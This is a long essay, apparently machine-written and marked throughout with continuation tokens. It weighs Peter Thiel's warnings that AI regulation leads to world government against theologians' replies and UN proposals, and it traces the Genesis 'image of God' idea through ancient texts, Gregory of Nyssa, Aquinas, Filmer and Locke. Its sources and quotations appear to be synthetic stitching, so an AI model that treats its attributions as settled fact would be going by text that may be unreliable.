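They argue mostly through fiction. In the comic *Watchmen*, Adrian Veidt fakes an alien invasion and kills millions of New Yorkers so that the United States and the Soviet Union will unite. The plan succeeds, which illustrates Thiel's point about fear. In the Japanese comic *One Piece*, a World Government has ruled for eight hundred years and suppressed old technology that might weaken it.

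The argument against a world state is serious even for people who do not expect an Antichrist. Customers can sometimes leave a company and refugees can sometimes leave a country, but nobody could leave a world state. If it made a mistake about AI, no other country would be doing things differently to reveal the mistake. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the San Francisco series surprisingly libertarian, and readers can accept much of the series as an ordinary warning about unchecked government.

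Thiel applied this to AI regulation in Nashville in September and October 2026. According to Tuddenham, he described regulation as a step towards "one world government" and accused Pope Leo of taking up AI to distract people from child abuse in the Church. He makes a subtler argument in his second essay with Wolfe, which the National Catholic Reporter dates to 13 July 2026. In the long extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), they claim that Pope Benedict XVI saw something of the Antichrist in the theologian Hans Küng, who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. Whatever Benedict thought of Küng, a single ethic for all humanity would be far more powerful if someone built it into the AI systems that everyone consults. That worry applies equally to a world regulator and to a company with a billion users.

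### What the theologians answer

Palaver has known Thiel since the early 1990s and helped to arrange the Innsbruck lectures. He had written his main reply to Thiel's earlier statements several months before, in February 2025. It concerns the *katechon*, Greek for "restrainer", a mysterious power that holds back lawlessness in 2 Thessalonians 2. Christians long identified it with the Roman Empire. In the twentieth century the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party, wanted several great empires to serve as restrainers against a single world order.

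Palaver grants that Thiel sees the danger in this idea, since a frightened world might accept a restrainer who turned out to be the Antichrist. But he thinks Thiel still places too much hope in political restrainers. Palaver fears a world divided among American, Chinese and Russian empires as much as Thiel fears a world state. He proposes instead a union of nations that give up some sovereignty without merging into one state. Following Pope Francis, he pictures it as a polyhedron, a solid with many faces, in which each people keeps its own character. He also quotes Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor executed by the Nazis, who thought the restraining state was "not God" and "not without guilt", but that God used it to keep the world from falling apart.

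This seems a better answer to Thiel than any attack on his motives, because it denies that people must choose between a world state and no common rules. But it is rather vague, and Palaver does not explain what the union would do if a member built a dangerous AI system and refused to stop.

The theologian Douglas Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, thinks the dilemma is not biblical, because in the New Testament the Antichrist brings about Armageddon, so nobody could choose between them. If the owners of technology companies collect everyone's data and automate everyone's work, he also doubts that the ordinary person, now "a fully dependent man", could keep his own way of life. Farrow comes closer to the objection from Genesis than Thiel's other critics do.

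Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on technology, attacks Thiel's view of people. nss magazine quotes him calling Thiel's career "a prolonged act of heresy against the liberal consensus", and Fortune (2026) reports that he sees a radical form of Western individualism and competition in Thiel's theories. Benanti also writes that Thiel does not believe humanity can be redeemed. If Benanti is right, this belief would help explain why Thiel expects so little from international cooperation. Thiel evidently enjoyed the charge of heresy, since he opens his second essay by joking about a priest who wondered whether to burn him at the stake.

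In Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome*, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro objects that Thiel casts regulation and caution as preparing the way for the Antichrist, and anyone who speeds up technology as part of the resistance. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, adds that nobody can discuss the details of a law in good faith if its supporters are the Antichrist's foot soldiers. He also observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. This resemblance is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

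A more awkward problem is that some of Thiel's villains are much like him. Veidt is a billionaire industrialist who puts his company's logo all over the rebuilt city. *Voyages* also discusses Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, in which a secretive research college appears to control the king and decides which of its inventions the public may know about. Thiel and Wolfe find the Antichrist in Bacon's story, but they do not discuss what the college has in common with a company that keeps its most powerful AI to itself.

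### How close the proposals come to a world government

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has made the best-known proposal for global rules. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked countries to develop a multilateral framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this would mean common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. He said of AI companies, "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He compared AI with aviation and medicine, where the public trusts manufacturers because governments hold them to account.

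International rules for aviation have not produced a world government, and Guterres did not propose a body that could overrule national governments. His host in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed earlier that month, is even weaker. The Next Web reported that its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines, and that neither the United States nor China signed. The three bills in Congress are stronger, but they would be national laws, and all of them leave U.S. states free to pass stricter ones.

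Thiel could reply that weak rules grow stronger, and Guterres gave him some support in September. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his warning that isolated and unverifiable pauses in AI development would not work, and that slowing it down would take "more than good intentions". Verification requires inspectors with access to data centres, and someone has to decide what happens to a country that keeps them out. Thiel is right that each of these steps would give somebody more power. But states have sent inspectors into one another's nuclear plants for decades without creating a world state, so AI inspections would not inevitably lead to one.

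### Which remedy fits the objection from Genesis

One way to spread power over AI is to spread its ownership, for example by giving every citizen a share in the companies. This would divide the profits fairly, but a person with one vote among three hundred million would have almost no noticeable control. Several companies in real competition would probably do more for that person, because he or she could leave a bad one.

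Open models come closest to giving each person an office. A developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, and anyone with enough computing power can use and change the model without asking permission. With an open model, the farmer would no longer depend on a system that its maker can switch off.

But nobody can recall a published model, and users can often train it to ignore the limits its maker built in. Dispersal and safety conflict most directly here, because publishing a dangerous model turns three possible sources of catastrophe into many thousands. The violence before the flood shows that royal rank does not make people trustworthy. It is also possible that nobody could control such a system, in which case distributing more copies would not help. MercoPress reports that Pope Leo, who worries about AI in few hands, also asked in August whether humanity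 might become "the victim of its own inventions".

Some kinds of dispersal carry less risk. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI, so that poorer countries could have a basic level of computing power. This would let more people build and use AI without anyone publishing the most dangerous models.

Safety measures can also make a seizure of power easier. A president who wanted loyal AI could misuse the power to place officials inside AI companies and decide which models the companies may release. Davidson and colleagues advise sharing the best models with more than one group, which would make a coup harder but would also give thieves more places to steal from. No arrangement removes both dangers, so people have to judge which is worse for a particular model.

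Public control, in which a government owns the most advanced AI, has the best support from Romans 13. In a democracy, it would give the power to people whom voters can remove. But a Kenyan, for example, would have no say over an AI system that the US government owned. When Guterres opened the UN's first global meeting on governing AI, he complained of an experiment on our societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

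Accountability can apply to whoever holds power over AI, including a company, a government or an international consortium, so it is the most useful remedy where dispersing that power would be too dangerous. But accountability alone does not give people the share in ruling that the objection requires. For that, the people whom AI affects would need some way to choose or remove the inspectors, and to change the rules the inspectors apply.

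If God has given every person a share in ruling, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to withhold part of it. Supporters of the objection from Genesis would therefore favour spreading each capability widely unless someone could show that it was too dangerous to spread. In those cases they would accept a few accountable holders, on better terms than Joseph gave the Egyptians. Others would have a right to the benefits, and the holders would have to justify their control again at regular intervals. The SAFE AI Act would be an early test of this position. Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take eighteen months to start. Supporters of the objection could vote for those emergency powers, but would want to know who could revoke them.

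## Whether the ancient evidence supports the contrast with kings

When Walter Kim wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Genesis had given everyone a royal dignity, he was making a historical claim as well as a theological one. The historical claim is that Judah's neighbours kept the title "image of a god" for their kings, and that the writer of Genesis 1 knew this and gave the title to everybody. If either part is wrong, Jews and Christians can still believe that God gave every person a share in ruling the earth, but they would have less reason to think that the writer had the powerful in mind.

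### The kings

The Mesopotamian evidence is limited. Middleton counts about half a dozen texts, from the thirteenth century BC to the sixth, in which someone calls a particular king the image of a particular god. The oldest is a hymn to Tukulti-Ninurta I, king of Assyria from 1243 to 1207 BC. In *Human Identity and Purpose Redefined*, the Old Testament scholar Catherine McDowell (2021) quotes a translation in which he alone is "the eternal image" of the god Enlil, who raised him like a father. The poet also describes the king's birth with a word for casting metal, which makes the king both the god's child and the god's statue.

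Most of the others are letters and reports to Assyrian kings of the seventh century BC. In the translations that Crouch collects, court scholars tell Esarhaddon that he is the image of Bel, of the sun god Shamash, or simply of a god. An astrologer tells an unnamed king that he is an image of Marduk, and that his servants suffered when he was angry with them. In a damaged letter, a priest seems to say that the king's word is as final as the gods'. Because all these men were writing to someone who could ruin them, their letters are better evidence of what an Assyrian king liked to hear than of what his subjects believed.

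A Mesopotamian myth that Crouch mentions in a footnote is better evidence that people thought of kings as a separate class. In it, the gods make human beings and also equip a king. Anu gives him a crown, Enlil a throne and Nergal weapons. The lines she quotes treat him as different from everyone else from the beginning, but they do not call him an image.

Egyptian scribes called their pharaohs images of gods far more often. Middleton dates most of these references to around the sixteenth century BC, before Israel existed. Crouch quotes texts in which a god calls the pharaoh "my living image" and a son who came out of his own body. RJS (2014), in *All Humanity is the Image of God*, reports Middleton's view that Egyptians thought of the pharaoh as a god in physical form, much like the statue in a temple. The name of Tutankhamun, who ruled in the fourteenth century BC, means "living image of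 Amun", and the priests who issued the decree on the Rosetta Stone were still calling their king a god's living image in 196 BC.

### Images who were not kings

Neither culture kept the title strictly for kings. Middleton mentions a Mesopotamian text in which an exorcist priest declares that his spell is Marduk's and that he himself is Marduk's image, presumably to claim authority over the demons. This exception barely weakens Middleton's case, because he already counts priests among the few who stood between the gods and everyone else.

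The *Instruction for Merikare* is a more serious problem, because it calls people in general the god's images more than a thousand years before the exile. In this Egyptian book of advice, a king tells his son how to govern and, near the end, praises the creator. In John Wilson's translation, which RJS quotes from Middleton's book, human beings are the god's cattle, and "They who have issued from his body are his images". Much of the passage resembles Genesis. The god made heaven and earth as they wished, drove back a water monster, gave their nostrils the breath of life, and made plants, animals, birds and fish to feed them.

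The date of the Egyptian *Instruction to Merikare* is uncertain. According to van den Dungen's *The Royal Instruction of Khety to Merikare*, most Egyptologists now date the text to the Twelfth Dynasty, about 1938 to 1759 BC, but Miriam Lichtheim placed it in Merikare's reign, perhaps two centuries earlier. The oldest surviving copy dates from the late fifteenth century BC. A scribe named Khaemwaset made it for himself and his "dear brother" Mahu, so at least some Egyptians were still reading the text long after it was written.

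The *Instruction of Ani*, a later Egyptian book of advice, may contain the same idea. The Thesaurus Linguae Aegyptiae's *Die Lehre des Ani (Version G)* dates one manuscript to the Twentieth Dynasty, roughly the twelfth century BC, from its handwriting. In the disputed passage, a son argues with his father. Some translators have him say that all people, not just the wise, are the god's images. In Lichtheim's translation, he says only that a man resembles the god if he listens to another man's answer, which is a much weaker claim about humanity.

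Merikare alone disproves the claim that nobody before Genesis called ordinary people images of a god. It also weakens the idea that calling everyone an image must threaten kings. The book is a manual for a king, and a few lines after the passage about images, its author says that the god made rulers for people, while those rulers were still "in the egg", to support the weak. He evidently saw no conflict between believing that everyone was the god's image and believing that the god had chosen who would rule them.

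In the Assyrian letter that contrasts the king most sharply with other people, a courtier quotes a proverb to Esarhaddon, "Man is a shadow of god". He asks whether man is also a shadow of man, and answers that the king is the god's perfect likeness. Crouch takes this to mean that the king is in a god's image and commoners are not. But even here the proverb, at least in this translation, allows every human being some resemblance to a god, and the courtier has to use a grander expression for the king.

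Stefan Maul, who studies cuneiform cultures at Heidelberg, takes this much further. In *Image des dieux et image de Dieu au Proche-Orient ancien* ("Image of the gods and image of God in the ancient Near East"), Maul (2019) argues that Genesis was neither an exception nor the first statement of the idea, and complains that people have often used it to prove the Bible's moral superiority. Mesopotamians had pictured their gods in human form since the third millennium BC. Middleton thinks the blood of the slaughtered god counts against humans, but Maul thinks it gave them their intelligence as well as their rebelliousness. In *Atrahasis*, he says, the human heartbeat is a lasting reminder that people are partly divine. He also thinks ordinary people dealt with the gods all the time, since anyone could offer a lamb, or only flour and oil, and look for the god's answer in it.

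This is a fair correction to writers who suppose that Babylonians thought of people as mere tools. But Maul is describing a nature that humans share with gods, while the people in Genesis also receive an office. In *Atrahasis*, humans have a god's flesh and blood and still have to carry the gods' baskets. No one in the Mesopotamian texts that these scholars cite calls a labourer the *ṣalmu* of a god. Judah's neighbours gave the title mainly, but not only, to kings.

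### What the writer could have known

Middleton doubts that the writer of Genesis 1 knew Merikare or Ani, because both are unusual and their idea disappears from later Egyptian thought. That is reasonable, but there is similar reason to doubt that the writer knew the royal texts. Most of the Egyptian royal texts are at least as old as the oldest copy of Merikare. The Assyrian letters were private and were kept in the palace at Nineveh. Enemy armies destroyed it in 612 BC, some fifteen years before Babylon's first large deportation from Jerusalem, so exiles are very unlikely to have read the letters.

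The writer of Genesis may not have needed to read the few surviving references to kings as images of a god. Middleton replies that these references belong to a royal ideology that people met everywhere, and Maul describes one way they might have met it. The god's statue regularly appeared in the temple courtyard and in processions, and only the king could stand beside it, for example at the New Year festival. A deportee who could not read Akkadian could watch this and understand that the king was supposed to be closest to Marduk, but he might never have heard anyone call the king an image.

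In his book, Middleton is more cautious about this than many people who repeat his conclusions. He calls the evidence for the chapter's date "fundamentally ambiguous", and he allows that the chapter may be older than the exile and that an editor may have added the image later. RJS also quotes him admitting that it is "no more than a plausible scenario" that the writer knew the Mesopotamian title and deliberately challenged it.

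An exilic date fits the scenario best, but other dates are possible and would change whom the writer was opposing. In the seventh century BC, the Assyrian king Esarhaddon listed Manasseh, king of Judah, among the vassals who had to send building materials to Nineveh, so a writer in Jerusalem then could have known how Assyrian kings presented themselves. He would also have had a king of his own nearby, so calling everyone royal would have taken more courage. If he wrote after the exile, any attack on Babylonian kingship would have come after it ended. The Persian kings who followed claimed to be chosen by their god Ahuramazda more than to be his image, and another biblical writer calls the Persian king Cyrus the Lord's anointed (Isaiah 45:1).

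Jeremiah 27:6 gives the contrast some support from inside the Bible. In this verse God says he has given the nations, and the wild animals too, to Nebuchadnezzar, the Babylonian king who later burned Jerusalem. Crouch cites it as an example of a king ruling over animals. So around the time of the exile, a Judean could speak of rule over the animals as something God had given to the king of Babylon, while in Genesis 1 God gives it to everyone. This is arguably better evidence than any of the Assyrian letters, because both passages are in Hebrew and the same small community passed them on. But nobody knows which came first, or whether either writer had the other in mind.

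### A lost story about Judah's own king

Crouch suspects that the king behind Genesis 1 was Judah's own. A king who is the image of a god represents that god to the people he rules. If every human being is the image, there are no people left to represent God to, only animals. Crouch doubts that anyone inventing a story about the whole human race would have chosen an idea that fitted it so awkwardly, so she thinks the writer was adapting an older story about the making of a king.

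Crouch infers from the psalms that in an earlier version of the creation story, God defeated the sea and made a king in his own image to continue the fight on earth. In Psalm 89, God crushes the sea monster Rahab and then raises up King David as a warrior. He sets the king's hand on the sea, and the king calls him father. In Psalm 18, God pulls the king out of deep waters and trains him for war. The Hebrew verbs and pronouns for the crowned human in Psalm 8 are all singular, as if the poem had once been about one man. In Crouch's account, the writer of Genesis 1 turned the sea monsters into ordinary creatures and removed both the battle and the king who would have been God's partner. He perhaps added "male and female" so that nobody could picture a single royal man.

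Crouch calls this "inevitably speculative", and no copy of the older story exists. If she is right, the writer deliberately removed a king, which seems to support Middleton. But in her account he did so because God needed no partner in creation, and if he lived during or after the exile, Judah had no king to fill the role. He might not have objected to one man ruling others.

The Genesis commentator Claus Westermann drew the opposite conclusion from the same oddity. He argued that the human race cannot represent God to itself, so the image probably did not come from ideas about kings. He also doubted that a priestly writer, for whom God appeared in glory at the sanctuary, would have let human beings stand in for God. He preferred a reading close to Barth's relational one. Crouch reports that Westermann allowed a possible echo of royal ideology in the commission to rule, but thought nobody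 had shown that the image itself came from that ideology.

On the usual reading, humans represent God to the rest of creation. Crouch thinks this is possible but unnatural. It may be less unnatural than she suggests, since she also notes that Assyrian kings decorated their palaces with scenes of themselves defeating lions. Still, Westermann was right to ask for separate evidence about the image, because royal language in verse 28 does not prove that "image" in verse 26 was a royal term too.

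### Children of God

In her earlier article, Crouch gives three reasons for doubting that the image means a statue like those kings set up in distant provinces. First, the comparison requires God to make humans "as" his image, not "in" it. Second, ancient people probably did not identify such statues with the king as closely as the comparison assumes. Third, God grants rule in a separate blessing, which suggests that the image did not already include it. She thinks the image means that humans are God's children, an idea that other writers from around the exile also used. In Isaiah 49, for example, God says that even if a mother forgot her baby, he would not forget his people. Rule over the earth might then follow, as when a parent hands over land to a grown child.

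McDowell adds evidence from the opening lines of the Babylonian *Enuma Elish*, where the god Anu is the "likeness" of his father Anshar. She accepts that the writer of Genesis gave everyone royal status, but she thinks that people are God's representatives because they are first his children, and that their value therefore does not depend on what they do.

Peter Gentry (2020), in *Humanity as the Divine Image in Genesis 1:26–28*, includes both family and kingship in the meaning of the image. He quotes F. J. Stendebach, who pointed out that the image can't mean ruling in Genesis 5:3, where Adam fathers Seth in his own image, or in 9:6, where God forbids murder. Gentry therefore gives the two Hebrew words different meanings, with "likeness" expressing the child's relation to God and "image" the king's relation to the world. He finds the same division in the Tell Fekheriye inscription, where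 he connects "likeness" with the ruler's devotion to his god and "image" with his power over his subjects. The division may be too tidy, since Genesis 5:3 uses both words for what Seth received from Adam.

The family readings do little to weaken the contrast with kings. Kings claimed to be the sons of gods as readily as they claimed to be their images, and in Psalm 2:7 God tells the king of Judah, "You are my son." If everyone in Genesis is God's child, being God's son no longer sets the king apart either. The family readings do change the relation between rank and work, because a king's child is royal from birth, long before being given anything to rule.

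### A priestly author and equal ranks

The laws that scholars assign to the Priestly writer and his school make it doubtful that he wanted to level ranks. Only Aaron and his descendants may be priests, and any outsider who comes too near the sanctuary must die (Numbers 3:10). When someone vows the value of a person to God, a man in his prime is valued at fifty shekels and a woman at thirty (Leviticus 27:3-4). In Numbers 16, a Levite named Korah tells Moses and Aaron that everyone in the congregation is holy, and asks why they set themselves above the rest. His argument is much like the objection from Genesis. God opens the ground under the rebels and burns up 250 men who had offered incense, and the priests hammer their bronze censers into a covering for the altar as a warning to anyone outside Aaron's family.

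The Priestly writer does not seem to have disliked kings either. In Genesis 17, which scholars usually assign to him, God promises Abraham and Sarah that kings will descend from them. In Genesis 35:11, also usually assigned to him, God tells Jacob to "be fruitful and multiply", repeating the blessing of Genesis 1:28, and then promises that kings will descend from Jacob. It would be odd for the writer to add kings to that blessing if he had meant Genesis 1 as an attack on monarchy.

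In defense of the royal reading, Middleton says he is agnostic about whether a single Priestly document ever existed, and that Genesis 1 and Leviticus may have different writers. His doubt is reasonable, but it makes the exilic date less secure, because scholars date Genesis 1 largely by dating the priestly material as a whole.

McDowell answers that priestly work originally belonged to everyone. In Genesis 2, God puts Adam in the garden "to cultivate it and to care for it". Elsewhere the Bible uses this pair of Hebrew verbs only for the duties of priests and Levites at the tabernacle, the tent where Israel worshipped in the desert. So she thinks calling Adam a priest is misleading, since his work was a human task that Israel's priests later took over. Søes, who rejects the royal explanation of the image, also thinks God installs human beings as priests in a temple the size of the world.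 On this view, Aaron's privileges belong to a later arrangement and do not contradict the original one. But most scholars think someone other than the Priestly writer wrote Genesis 2, so McDowell's evidence is more useful for understanding the finished book than for understanding that writer.

The Priestly writer's account of food is better evidence that he himself thought God could change the first arrangement. In Genesis 1:29 God gives people only plants to eat, but after the flood he allows them meat (9:3). Perhaps ranks among people were a similar concession. This helps the defenders, but it also helps supporters of monarchy, who can say that God allowed kings later because people had become violent.

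Exodus suggests a simpler explanation. In chapter 29, also from the priestly material, Moses puts a "holy crown" on Aaron's head and anoints him with oil, as prophets and priests elsewhere in the Bible anoint kings. The Priestly writer who gave everybody rule over the earth also gave the high priest a crown. He probably saw no conflict, since treating people as equal in one respect did not commit him to treating them as equal in others. A Catholic bishop can likewise teach that all the baptized are royal without thinking that all of them may say Mass.

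### An attack, a borrowed title or an open text

The evidence does not support the boldest historical claim, that the writer of Genesis 1 deliberately attacked monarchy. He mentions no human king in the chapter, he seems to have welcomed kings later on, and Merikare shows that an author could call everyone an image while advising a ruler. He may plausibly have had the narrower aim of denying that the king of Babylon stood closer to God than a Judean digging a canal did. That would fit his refusal to name the sun and moon, which the Babylonians worshipped as gods. But this is a guess about his motives, as Middleton more or less concedes.

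Good evidence supports the more modest claim that the writer took language mostly used about kings and applied it to all humans. His word for "rule" also describes the king's dominion from sea to sea in Psalm 72:8, and Psalm 8 describes humans as crowned. Crouch and McDowell disagree with Middleton about what the image is, but both accept that Genesis extends something royal to everyone. Westermann allowed a possible royal echo in the commission. The modest claim does not depend on an exilic date or on the writer's opinion of any government. The objection from Genesis requires no further historical claim, and people who use it should not say that Genesis 1 began as a protest against tyrants.

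The text is at least open to egalitarian use, since readers used it that way long before they knew about Assyrian titles. Around AD 200, the rabbis who compiled the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, taught that God began with one human being so that nobody could say, "My father was greater than yours." They also taught that the coins a man stamps with one seal all come out alike, while God, the King of kings, stamps every person with Adam's seal and no two are the same. But readers could also use the text to rank people. The apostle Paul, who knew Genesis well, told the Christians of Corinth that a man is "the image and glory of God" and that a woman is the glory of man (1 Corinthians 11:7).

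## Whether equal rule over animals limits rule over people

A king could accept everything that defenders of the royal reading find in Genesis 1 and still claim to rule his subjects. He could agree that every human being is royal, that all people are equally the image of God, and that they together rule the fish, the birds, the livestock and the earth. He could then point out that this shared rule does not extend to people, so his claim to rule his subjects does not deny their equal share in it.

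The main gap in the objection from Genesis is that equal rule over animals may not limit rule over people. Christians have been trying to close this gap since at least the fourth century. Their arguments establish something, but less than some people who use them think.

### From animals to people in four steps

In its simplest form, the argument goes like this:

1. God gave the commission to rule to every human being.
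2. The commission covers the earth and its animals, and it does not cover any human being.
3. So nobody has a right from birth to rule another person.
4. So anyone who does rule other people needs some further ground for it.

The third step does not quite follow from the first two. Suppose a man's will leaves his house to all his children equally and does not mention his shop. One child may still own the shop under another document. Similarly, the third step follows only if God gave nobody a right to rule people in some other way, such as by making him a father or making him wiser than his neighbours. Most of the classic disputes about this verse are about whether God gave anyone such a right.

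The conclusion requires rulers to justify their authority, but it does not forbid government. A judge, a ship's captain and the mother of a three-year-old may have good grounds for telling someone else what to do, but they cannot claim that right by birth. Paul's claim in Romans 13 that God appoints the authorities would be another ground, if it is true of the ruler in question. An argument that a few people may never hold great power over many needs additional premises.

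This result matters more than it may seem to today, when almost everyone agrees that rulers need to justify their power. For much of history, many educated people thought that a ruler's birth was enough to justify it.

### Rule over people before and after the Fall

Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, made the fiercest ancient use of the argument in *In Ecclesiasten Homiliae*, his sermons on Ecclesiastes from about AD 380. In the fourth sermon, he discusses the verse where the speaker, traditionally King Solomon, boasts of buying slaves. Gregory addresses him directly: "Have you forgotten the limits of your authority?" (Andrew Maguire's translation). He argues that humans may rule only irrational creatures, quoting Genesis 1:26 as proof. He adds that cattle have never given birth to human children, so nobody can have acquired people along with a herd.

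Gregory then asks how many obols, which were small Greek coins, the buyer paid for the image of God. He argues that God gave human beings authority over everything on earth, and that people who are for sale come with their assets. Whoever auctions a human being is therefore also auctioning the land, the sea and the islands, which no buyer could afford. Even God would not enslave people, because Paul says that God does not take back his gifts. If moths ate the contract of sale, nobody could tell which of the two men was the master, since both breathe the same air and turn into the same dust.

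*The 'Whole Humanity'* (2009), an article on this sermon, describes it as the most unequivocal condemnation of slavery in any ancient text that we know. Scholars disagree about what Gregory wanted from it. Huffmaster (2019) thinks he was using slavery as a contrast to make a theological claim about God's authority, not calling for abolition. Breedlove and Fogleman (2024), in *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, report that other readers think his real target was the pride of the rich. They reply that he cared about both the slave's freedom and the owner's pride. Gregory also thought that rule over things had limits. Breedlove and Fogleman point out that in the same sermon he condemns digging for gold, because God gave people only what they can grow.

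The argument works whichever of these Gregory cared about most, because it depends on who the slave is. A more serious limitation is that he was talking about owning people. An emperor who taxed and judged people without buying them could have heard the argument without thinking it applied to him. Gregory later preached at the funerals of the emperor's wife and daughter, and he does not seem to have thought it wrong to be an emperor.

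A few decades later, Augustine applied the same verse to kings as well in *The City of God*. He wrote that God meant his rational creatures to rule only irrational ones, "not man over man, but man over the beasts", and that the first righteous men were shepherds and not kings. This is a very broad version of the third step, but Augustine used it to explain slavery without asking anyone to end it. He argued that since God did not create people as masters and slaves, slavery must have come from sin, and he thought it was a just punishment. He noted that the word "slave" first appears in the Bible when Noah curses his son's family. He concluded that slaves should serve with good will until God brings all human power to an end.

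Sin is a weak further ground for ruling people because, if everyone has sinned, it justifies anyone in ruling anyone. Augustine observed that wicked masters often own religious slaves, so the punishment of slavery often falls on the better of the two. Perhaps a believer can see sin as the reason God allows masters to exist, but it gives no basis for deciding who should be a master.

In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas asked whether anyone would have ruled anyone else if human beings had never disobeyed God (*Summa Theologiae*, "Whether in the state of innocence man would have been master over man?"). He quoted Augustine's line as an objection to his own view, and answered that "master" has two meanings. In the first sense, a master uses a slave for the master's own purposes. This is painful for the slave, who has to give up what ought to be his, so it could not have happened in Eden.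 In the second, a master governs free people by directing them towards their own good or the common good, and Aquinas thought this would have happened even without sin.

Aquinas gives two reasons. People naturally live together, and because each pursues different things, somebody has to look after what they have in common. And if one person had surpassed the others in knowledge and virtue, it would have been wrong for those gifts not to benefit everyone else. He supports this with Augustine's remark that just people command in order to serve, which comes immediately before the passage about animals. He was therefore fairly faithful to Augustine, who had objected to domination more than to leadership.

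Aquinas supplies the kind of ground the fourth step requires, but his second reason could help people who claim a right to govern because they understand AI best. Leo XIV rejects that claim. A duty to use one's knowledge for other people is also not a right to command them. A doctor uses her knowledge for her patients, but they may still refuse an operation. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas says that everyone should have some share in government, because people defend an arrangement they have a part in.

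### Filmer and the heir of Adam

Sir Robert Filmer, a landowner in Kent, argues in *Observations upon Aristotle's Politiques* (1652) that God made Adam king of everyone when he told him to subdue the earth and gave him dominion over all creatures. Filmer calls Adam "monarch of the whole world" and says that Adam's descendants could own something only if he gave it to them, allowed them to have it, or left it to them.

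In *Patriarcha*, written around 1640, Filmer answers a view he found among both Catholics and Protestants, that people are born free and may choose their own form of government. He quotes a version from the Jesuit cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who argued that God gave power to no particular person, because all are equal by nature, and so must have given it to the people as a whole. Filmer replies that nobody has ever been born free, because every child is born subject to a parent. He says that Adam's children and grandchildren were subject to Adam, and he concludes that the commandment to honour one's father is also a commandment to obey the king.

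Filmer finds many fathers with royal power in Genesis. In *Political discourses of Sir Robert Filmer, Baronet*, the 1680 collection that includes *Patriarcha*, he points out that Judah sentenced his daughter-in-law to burn and that Abraham led 318 men to war. Middleton thinks God broke up an empire at Babel, but Filmer thinks God gave each family its own language there so that every new nation would start with a father in charge.

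Filmer says that modern kings, though not their subjects' fathers, are the heirs of the first fathers, or that people should regard them as such. In his view, Adam always has exactly one true heir, even if nobody knows who it is. He also argues that no human law can limit a king, since no country lets children sue their father for governing them unjustly.

So Filmer thought fatherhood was the other document. He also had some good arguments against government by consent. If people are free by nature, it is hard to see how a majority can bind a minority that never agreed. Nor can parents sign away their children's freedom. The population also changes every minute as people die and are born, so nobody could ever collect its consent. When voters choose representatives, the representatives hand the difficult business to a committee, and a few active members end up running everything.

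But Filmer's theory fails on its own terms. If Adam has only one true heir, at most one king in the world is legitimate by birth. Filmer answers that people should obey a usurper who has ruled for so long that nobody remembers the rightful line. Birth then hardly matters, and almost anyone who holds power for long enough would be entitled to obedience. Filmer also has to say that when God made Saul king of Israel, God gave Saul a father's power over his own father, Kish.

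### Locke's answer

The English philosopher John Locke published his reply in 1689 as the first of his *Two Treatises of Government*. Its fourth chapter is entirely about Genesis 1:28, and in it he defends the first two steps of the argument.

Locke begins with the list of creatures. He argues that the Hebrew words for "every living thing that moveth" are the ones Genesis uses a few verses earlier for wild animals and creeping things, before any human being existed. When God renews the grant after the flood, he lets Noah's family eat everything that moves. Locke says that if such words included people, "princes might eat their subjects too". Psalm 8 also mentions sheep, oxen, birds and fish among the things under human feet, but no people.

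Locke then asks who received the grant. God speaks to "them", in the plural. If Eve was there, she must be "lady, as well as he lord of the world". If God had not yet made her, "them" can only mean the human race. Noah's sons receive the later grant jointly with their father. Filmer had suggested that they would enjoy it only under Noah or after his death. Locke replies that the same blessing tells them to have children, so on Filmer's reading they would have needed Noah's permission to sleep with their wives, or had to wait until he died 350 years later.

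Filmer's next text was Genesis 3:16, where God tells Eve after she has eaten the fruit that her husband will rule over her. Filmer called this the original grant of government. Locke found it strange that God would make Adam a monarch while punishing them both and preparing to send him out to dig for his food. He read the verse as a prediction of what would usually happen to women, and thought they had no more duty to put up with it than to suffer in childbirth if someone found a remedy. He added that if the verse did create monarchs, every husband would be one. Locke also repeatedly pointed out that the commandment Filmer relied on, "Honour thy father", continues "and thy mother".

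Locke opens *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* by summarizing what he thinks he has proved. Adam had no such authority. If he had, his heirs would have no right to it. If they did, no law of God or nature settles who the right heir is. Even if one did, people lost track of Adam's eldest line long ago.

Waldron points out in *God, Locke, and Equality* that Filmer could expect most respectable people to agree with him, while belief in equality marked a person as unsound and possibly dangerous. On Waldron's account, Locke held that God had created "all of us lords, all of us kings". Anyone who claimed power over others had to justify it from that starting point, and Waldron's list of such people includes employers and landowners as well as princes. This is the burden in the fourth step, and it evidently applies to more than governments.

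Waldron separates this basic equality from equality as a policy, such as equal incomes. Locke could believe in the first and still accept that some people would own much more than others. Waldron also admits that Locke sometimes wavered on basic equality, most clearly about husbands and wives. Despite his jokes about Filmer and Eve, Locke granted "a foundation in nature" for a wife's subjection.

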